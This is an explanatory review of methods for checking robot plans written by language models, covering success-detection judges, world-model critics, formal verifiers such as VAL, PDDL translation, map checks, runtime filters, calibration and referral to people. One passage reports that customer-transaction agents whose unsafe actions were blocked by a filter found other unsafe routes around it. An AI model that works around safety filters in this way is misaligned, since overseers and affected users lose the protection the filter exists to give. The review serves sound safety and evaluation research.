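| Its base model | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% | 0.900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% | 0.862 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% | 0.865 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 0.861 |
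| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 92.5% | 74.4% | 0.869 |

Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 11) on 268 held-out recordings of the SO-101 arm, a type of robot that also appears in the training data. On 459 recordings from labs and robots outside the robot-specific training, the fine-tuned model's AUROC was 0.009 lower than the base model's (interval 0.022 lower to 0.003 higher), so fine-tuning may have slightly reduced performance there or had no effect.

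The second set of recordings must be harder to judge, since the base model and the four general-purpose models also did much worse on it. Part of RoboJev's fall from 95% to 78% therefore has nothing to do with fine-tuning. RoboJev lost 17 points, compared with 9 for its base model.

On unfamiliar robots, the average gap between RoboJev's stated probability of success and the actual success rate also grew, from 3 to 15 percentage points, and it often underestimated the chance that an attempt had succeeded. A laboratory using such a judge on a new robot would therefore need some labelled recordings of that robot to set the threshold.

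These results come from a single independent researcher, who acknowledges inspecting the test sets during development. Some training labels came from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so RoboJev may have learned those models' mistakes.

### Newer general and robotics models

The four general-purpose models in Chen's comparison are much newer than those that Navasardyan and colleagues tested, and they scored much higher on recordings of the SO-101 arm. Chen's four models scored between 92% and 93%, while in the other study Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78. Both studies took their recordings of this arm from the ArmnetBench collection, but they used different selections.

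Better models probably explain some of this difference, but the studies also selected attempts differently. Chen included attempts by all seven control programs, while Navasardyan and colleagues kept only those by the most successful one, whose failures may look more like successes. The newer models scored 74–79% on the second set of recordings, which suggests that they are still far from reliable. These newer models received fewer frames than RoboJev, and none of Chen's tests measures contact-rich assembly separately.

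Success detection is now one of the main functions of Google's robotics models. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) lists the main difficulties as hidden objects, poor lighting, ambiguous instructions and the need to combine several camera views. The model can zoom in on part of an image and run code to measure it, which raised its success at reading industrial gauges from 86% to 93%. Zooming in is similar to cropping, though it is easier to read a gauge from a picture than to judge how well a peg fits.

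Its successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, works on continuous video. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) claim that it detects success more accurately than the other models they compared. They report 91.3% accuracy at finding the moment when an event happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and 57.4% accuracy at identifying which fifth of a task the robot had reached. These are the company's own evaluations. They test the model on tasks as the robot carries them out, so they do not show how well it would check a plan in advance.

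### Predicting what a plan would do

A camera cannot photograph the result of a plan that the robot has not yet carried out, but a program can try to predict it. Eze and Crick (2026), in *Verify2Act*, use a world model, a neural network trained to predict how a scene will change after an action. Their system works in three stages:

1. GPT-4o looks at the scene and proposes three plans.
2. The world model predicts the scene after each action. It predicts a compact numerical description of the image, which takes less computation than a full picture.
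3. A critic, also a trained network, checks whether each change is plausible and whether the final scene meets the goal. The robot carries out the best plan that passes, or GPT-4o revises its proposals up to twice.

When the instruction was "put the red block to the left of the blue block", the critic rejected a plan because the red block was not on the left in the predicted scene. A text-only judge would have had to work this out from words.

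Eze and Crick tested Verify2Act on a small robot arm with six tasks and ten attempts at each. It succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts, compared with 32 when the robot carried out GPT-4o's first plan. That first plan was already correct in 56 of 60 cases, and Verify2Act raised this to 60, a difference that chance alone could explain. At least 14 of the 18 additional successes must therefore have come from fewer execution failures, even though both set-ups used the same low-level skills.

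Verify2Act may have chosen plans that were easier to carry out, or the gripper may have worked better in its trials. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. The published breakdown for GPT-4o alone also contains a small error, since its shares of successes, planning failures and execution failures add up to 103%.

A separate test measured how well the system checks plans, without using the gripper. On 42 real scenes, the researchers simulated every valid plan to find out which would work, then had the system rank them. It put a correct plan first in 71% of scenes when working from the camera image, compared with about 6% for a random choice. This rose to 98% when a program first estimated the blocks' positions and drew a clean picture of them in the style of the training data. With an older world model in the same system, the figures were 24% from the camera image and 71% from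 the clean picture. In the robot trials with the older model, plans the critic approved succeeded 59% of the time and plans it did not approve succeeded 67% of the time, so its approval did not predict success.

Each round of planning took 24 seconds with Verify2Act and 3.4 seconds with GPT-4o alone. In a simulated task with cluttered nuts, Verify2Act succeeded in 58% of episodes, compared with 17% for GPT-4o alone. However, 38% of the plans its critic accepted in that task failed.

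On the real arm, the system worked with only four coloured blocks on a table and used three skills: putting a block in a bin, on another block or beside one. The program that redraws the scene works only for blocks lying on the table. Eze and Crick have yet to test other shapes, objects with moving parts such as doors, and tasks that depend on close contact, all of which a robot would meet in an ordinary kitchen.

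## What formal checkers and statistical correction add

Self-grounded verification, panels, retrieval and fine-tuning are all meant to make a language model a better judge. Another approach is to assume that the judge will make mistakes and limit their effect. A program can make the final decision, statistics can correct for known error rates, or a person can settle the doubtful cases.

### The model proposes and a verifier decides

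*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop in which a language model writes a candidate plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether every precondition holds or the plan stays within a time limit. Soft critics comment on style and the user's preferences. If every hard critic accepts the plan, it goes to the robot. Otherwise, a controller program combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model writes another plan.

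In this design, a language model may act as a soft critic but not a hard one. VAL or a simulator can act as a hard critic. People work outside the loop. An expert approves the formal model once per domain, and the user fills gaps in the request once per problem.

If the hard critics are sound, a bad suggestion uses up another round but is never approved as a plan. The loop can still end without a plan, because the verifier can only approve plans that the model proposes. Kambhampati and colleagues report that with VAL as critic and up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) paired OpenAI's o1 with external verifiers and described the same limit. It also found that a smaller, cheaper model in such a loop can match or outperform o1 in some domains.

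The Gemini judge tested by Bohnet and colleagues nearly matched VAL on the easier problems, which undercuts the stronger claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that language models cannot verify plans at all. A sound verifier is still useful, because a judge that is usually right cannot guarantee that its verdict on the next plan is correct.

A stronger objection is that an ordinary planning program can find the plan without a language model if a complete formal model exists. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that such a program can be orders of magnitude more efficient. Their loop makes more sense when the formal model covers only part of the problem, as it does in a home.

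### How VAL finds an unmet precondition

VAL grew out of a planning competition. Howey and Long (2003) report in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* that the organisers had defined exactly what each construct in the competition's language meant. These definitions settled what counts as a valid plan, so a program could check whether a plan was valid.

In the simplest form of PDDL, a state s is a set of facts, and an action a adds some facts and deletes others. If the preconditions of a hold in s, the next state is

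s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Suppose a planner adds a spoon to the coffee plan and writes PickUp(Mug), Place(CoffeeMachine), PickUp(Spoon), ToggleOn(CoffeeMachine), PickUp(Mug), Place(DiningTable). The table leaves out facts that don't affect the result, such as whether objects are within reach.

| Step | Precondition | Holds? | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. PickUp(Mug) | HandEmpty | Yes | Holding(Mug) | HandEmpty |
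| 2. Place(CoffeeMachine) | Holding(Mug) | Yes | HandEmpty, In(Mug, CoffeeMachine) | Holding(Mug) |
| 3. PickUp(Spoon) | HandEmpty | Yes | Holding(Spoon) | HandEmpty |
| 4. ToggleOn(CoffeeMachine) | Off(CoffeeMachine) | Yes | On(CoffeeMachine), Full(Mug) | Off(CoffeeMachine) |
| 5. PickUp(Mug) | HandEmpty | No | – | – |

VAL would report that step 5 needs an empty hand. The hand is full because the robot picked up the spoon in step 3. The planner can delete step 3 or have the robot put the spoon down before step 5. The better repair depends on whether the user wanted a spoon, which VAL has no information about.

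### When a language model writes the formal problem

VAL only checks a plan against a formal model of the room, so a mistake in the model can let a faulty plan through. Writing formal models takes expert work, and researchers have tried to give the job to language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), calls this step the bottleneck and reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL are semantically correct on one benchmark. Both numbers come from *Planetarium*, by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). GPT-4o scored 24.8% without examples or extra training, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after fine-tuning, the best result in the study. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

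Zuo and colleagues gave each model a written description of a task and a file defining the available actions. The model had to write a PDDL file specifying the starting state and the goal. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Because many different PDDL files can describe the same problem, a program converted each answer and the reference file into graphs and tested whether they were equivalent.

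For GPT-4o, 96.1% of the files were readable and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but about 70% were solvable and wrong. A planning program could solve such a problem and VAL could approve the solution, even though the user had asked for something else.

Some of these errors were less serious than misunderstanding the request. The models often added object types that the supplied action file did not use, probably because published versions of the same domains use them. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

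Fine-tuning can help much more than it did in that study. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems from 13 domains. Training raised the share of its files that were readable from 76.3% to 85.7%, and the share of readable files that were solvable from 9.7% to 80.1%. The resulting plans agreed with those for the correct files in 80.1% of cases, up from 10.9%. However, the task descriptions came from fixed templates, and people's requests to a robot are less regular.

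Jiang and colleagues also sent error messages from a planning program back to the model, which raised the share of solvable problems only to 80.7%. In one example, the model had left out a road between two places, so no truck could make the delivery. The model added the road after the messages showed it was missing. But a planning program doesn't check whether a road is real or invented, and it raises no error about a wrong fact if the problem can still be solved.

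### Temporal logic as a guide for the judge

Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, combine a language-model judge with linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Their system checks a household plan before the robot moves:

1. A language model translates the task into a formula.
2. A program called Spot checks the formula's syntax, and the model gets up to three more attempts if there is an error.
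3. The judge goes through the plan one action at a time. It sees a few neighbouring actions and the terms from the formula, and decides whether to keep, move or remove the action or add a missing step before it.
4. The system repeats this pass until the plan stops changing.

For making tea, the paper gives the formula F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve), where F means "at some point". This requires all three events, in any order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water could satisfy it. To require adding tea before serving, the formula would need an extra part such as ¬serve U add_tea, which means "no serving until someone has added tea". No program tests the plan against the formula. The logic only supplies terms for the prompt, so the system has no guarantee like VAL's.

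The researchers tested the system on plans for 71 household tasks and counted differences from a reference plan. The 1B model in the table is the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which also wrote the plans.

| Checking method | Judge | Missing actions | Extra actions | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| Compare neighbouring actions | 1B | 10.38 | 11.40 | 19.04 |
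| Reason step by step | 1B | 10.38 | 9.35 | 16.80 |
| Reason with a sliding window | 1B | 10.38 | 13.47 | 22.84 |
| VerifyLLM | 1B | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| VerifyLLM | Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
| VerifyLLM without the logic | Claude | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |

All three simple prompts left the plans with more order errors than no checking. VerifyLLM did better, but most of its improvement came from the larger model. Replacing the 1B model with Claude removed 5.7 order errors per plan, while the logic removed 0.3. Grigorev and colleagues call both parts critical, but their results do not support that claim for the logic. They did not try the simple prompts with Claude. Even the best version of VerifyLLM hardly reduced the number of missing actions, although finding missing prerequisites was one of its main purposes.

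The scoring is also a problem, because most household tasks have many valid plans and the researchers compared each plan with only one reference plan. They counted order errors position by position and added the number of extra steps. If the five-step coffee plan is the reference, adding a harmless walk to the counter at the start puts every later action in the wrong position, so a plan that works gets six order errors. An empty plan would get none, and Grigorev and colleagues do not report plan lengths, so shorter plans may explain part of the improvement.

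The sliding window is another difference from VAL. A window of 5 gave the best F-score, 0.65, compared with 0.58 for 3 and 0.54 for 7. If the robot picked up a spoon 20 steps ago and still holds it, a judge with a narrow window lacks that information, while VAL tracks it through a plan of any length.

### Checking instructions against a map

A program can also compare a plan with what the robot's sensors currently detect. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, a system that checks programs in two stages. Before the run, a compiler looks for misspelled commands, wrong parameters and commands in an invalid order, such as navigating before the robot has started its mapping software. During the run, VeBot checks each instruction against the latest map to test whether a route is clear, whether the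 robot can reach its destination and whether an object is within the arm's range.

If the destination is in an area the robot has not seen yet, VeBot sends the robot to the nearest reachable point, updates the map and checks again. If an instruction would cause a collision, the language model receives the reason and rewrites that part of the program.

On 35 simulated household tasks, VeBot succeeded more than 88% of the time with each of five language models, while three other methods stayed below 60%. On a real robot in a single room, it succeeded in 12 to 14 of 15 tasks, depending on the model. The other methods had the language models write Python, while VeBot used a simpler command language and gave clearer error messages, so the comparison doesn't show how much the map checks contributed.

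"Success" here means that the program ran without errors or collisions. Some of the tasks were vague remarks such as "I am thirsty", and a program that sent the robot to an empty corner and stopped would count as a success. These results therefore do not measure how often the robot did what the user wanted. The map can also be out of date by the time the robot moves, and Nie and colleagues leave unexpected changes in the surroundings to future work.

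### Filters that block unsafe actions

A runtime filter applies safety rules to each action just before the robot carries it out. If a rule forbids running the microwave with metal inside, the filter blocks the action, whatever caused the planner's mistake. According to a review by Samani and Atkeson (2026), *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a filter can block only violations that its model can predict. A runtime monitor switches control to a backup system when danger is near. It must do this early enough for the backup to work.

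Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in agents based on language models. They cite a household study in which monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

Blocking individual actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. A survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of software agents that handled customer transactions, in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Similarly, if a filter stops a household robot from microwaving soup in a tin, the robot might put the sealed tin on the stove. The finding about software agents comes from one study, and the survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest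 rating for certainty of evidence.

The next table applies these checks to some hypothetical faults.

| Fault | VAL | Map check | Runtime filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan never switches the coffee machine on | Catches it if the formal goal includes a full mug | Misses it | Misses it |
| Someone has left a chair in the way | Misses it if the formal model has no chair | Catches it if the chair is on the map | Catches it if the filter predicts collisions |
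| The robot microwaves a metal spoon | Catches it if a precondition rules out metal | Misses it | Catches it if a rule forbids it |
| The manufacturer has recalled the machine | Misses it unless someone has updated the model | Misses it | Misses it unless someone has updated the rules |

### Why ranking can gain from repetition

Taking the majority of several verdicts does not help if the judge is biased toward approval. Repeated judging can still help in choosing between two plans, because a bias that raises both scores equally does not change which is higher.

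Suppose a good plan deserves a score of 6, a faulty plan deserves 4, and the pass mark is 5. The judge adds 3 points to every plan out of leniency, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3. If the random errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the probabilities are:

| Result | One score per plan | Average of 16 scores per plan |
|---|---|---|
| The judge approves the faulty plan | 75% | 99.6% |
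| The judge ranks the good plan above the faulty one | 68% | 97% |

Averaging removes the random error and leaves the leniency. That makes the wrong approval almost certain but the ranking much more reliable.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea with finer scores. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it writes one down. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely score, while this method averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a judge gives plan A a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, plan A scores 4.6. If the chances for plan B are 90% and 10%, plan B scores 4.9. An ordinary judge would give both plans a 5.

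They tested the method mainly on Terminal-Bench, a set of software tasks that agents carry out through the command line. An ordinary judge gave successful and failed attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons, and the finer scores eliminated these ties. A single round of finer scoring picked the successful attempt 74.7% of the time, about as often as an ordinary judge did with 16 rounds. Sixteen rounds of finer scoring raised this to 77.5%, and averaging over three separate criteria gave 78.3%. In an online post from April, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had reported 78.9% for the combined method.

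Repetition helps far less than in the invented example. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to correlated biases on harder cases. If a failed attempt looks especially convincing, the judge gives it more undeserved credit than the successful one, and that extra credit does not cancel out.

Breaking ties can also produce wrong answers. In 100 comparisons of one pair of attempts, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale chose the better attempt 12 times and called a tie 88 times. The finer method on the same scale chose correctly 69 times and wrongly 31 times. Settling the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices, so it is fairer to put the gain at about 13. A 20-point scale raised correct choices to 77.

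Kwok and colleagues also tested their method on 500 pairs of videos in which robots followed the same instruction but made different amounts of progress. The method chose the better video in 87.4% of pairs, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary judge based on the same model. The videos show finished attempts, so the result does not show how well the method would rank written plans.

Ranking plans cannot replace approving them, because the best of several plans may still be bad. If all five candidate plans ignore the dirty mug, the robot will serve coffee in it whichever plan ranks first. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of single attempts. Choosing among five attempts with the finer scores raised this to 86.5%, while always choosing correctly would have raised it to 92.1%.

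### Correcting a success rate

If an evaluator knows how often a judge is wrong, the robot's true success rate can be estimated from the judge's verdicts. If SR is the true success rate, and TPR and TNR are again the shares of successes and failures that the judge recognises, the judge approves a share A of all runs:

A = SR × TPR + (1 − SR) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for SR gives

SR = (A + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

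Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For the earlier example with GPT-5's error rates, it gives (0.476 + 0.78 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.78 − 1) = 0.256 / 0.64 = 0.40, the robot's true success rate.

The formula corrects an average and leaves individual verdicts unchanged. More than a quarter of the approved runs in that example are failures, and the calculation doesn't identify which ones. It can help a laboratory compare two robots, but not decide whether a robot should carry out a particular plan.

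The correction also needs runs with known outcomes. If the evaluator estimates TPR from 100 successes and TNR from 100 failures, and the judge then assesses 1,000 new runs, the estimate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled runs, so collecting more verdicts would hardly reduce it. A weak judge increases the uncertainty. With the rates that Andrade and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Lite, the divisor would be 0.30 instead of 0.64, and the correction would more than triple any error in the approval rate.

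The most serious danger is that the judge's error rates change. Samani and Atkeson describe an experiment in which GPT-4 checked 100 of its own Blocksworld plans. It approved 54 of the 55 valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones. In a similar experiment by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 approved only 17 of 45 invalid plans. An evaluator who used the error rates from the second experiment to correct the 92 approvals in the first would estimate that 93% of the plans were valid, when only 55% were.

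Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend estimating reliability on the kinds of input that the system will receive, and again after any change to the model or the machine. A new planner also requires new labels, because some planners' failures are harder for judges to detect than others'. Even when a planner has done well so far, a random sample of its plans should still go to a reliable check so that any later decline can be detected.

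Known error rates also help an engineer decide whether to use a judge. In the experiment that Samani and Atkeson describe, 100 checks by GPT-4 would have stopped seven invalid plans and one valid plan. Using the judge makes sense only if avoiding seven bad runs is worth more than the cost of the checks and the loss of one good run.

### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner that asks the user for help when it can't tell which action the user wants. The language model proposes several next actions and scores how likely each is to be right. KnowNo keeps every action that scores above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose.

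The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. Suppose the user wants the kept actions to include the correct one at least 90% of the time, and there are 100 example instructions. The engineer records the score of the correct action in each example, then sets the threshold so that at least 91 of these actions pass, one more than 90% to allow for the limited number of examples.

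In the coffee task, "bring me the mug" might leave two candidate actions, PickUp(BlueMug) and PickUp(WhiteMug), and the robot would ask which mug the user means. Both actions are possible, so VAL cannot determine which is correct unless the formal goal already specifies the right mug.

Such a robot asks more questions if its language model scores actions poorly, because the threshold must be low enough to keep the correct action, which lets many wrong ones pass too. The 90% guarantee still holds unless the new instructions differ in kind from the calibration examples. The guarantee is an average, so the robot may do much worse on some types of request. It also covers only one choice at a time, so a task with five such choices needs a stricter threshold or calibration on whole tasks.

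The same method could let a judge approve some plans, reject others and refer the rest to a person, though this appears to be untested on household plans. Offering the judge an "uncertain" option would probably not be enough, since the judges in the study by Andrade and colleagues almost never chose it. Scoring each plan several times on a finer scale and applying a threshold to the scores might identify doubtful plans better.

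A checking program can give the second opinion instead of a person. In a Sudoku experiment by Samani and Atkeson, a system used a checking program's feedback to learn when it could rely on a language model's verdict. The system called the program less often and stayed nearly as accurate as when the program checked every move. No program can check everything in a household plan, and people raise false alarms too, as they did in the study by Wang and colleagues. A person is most useful for questions about intent, such as how many plates the dinner table needs.
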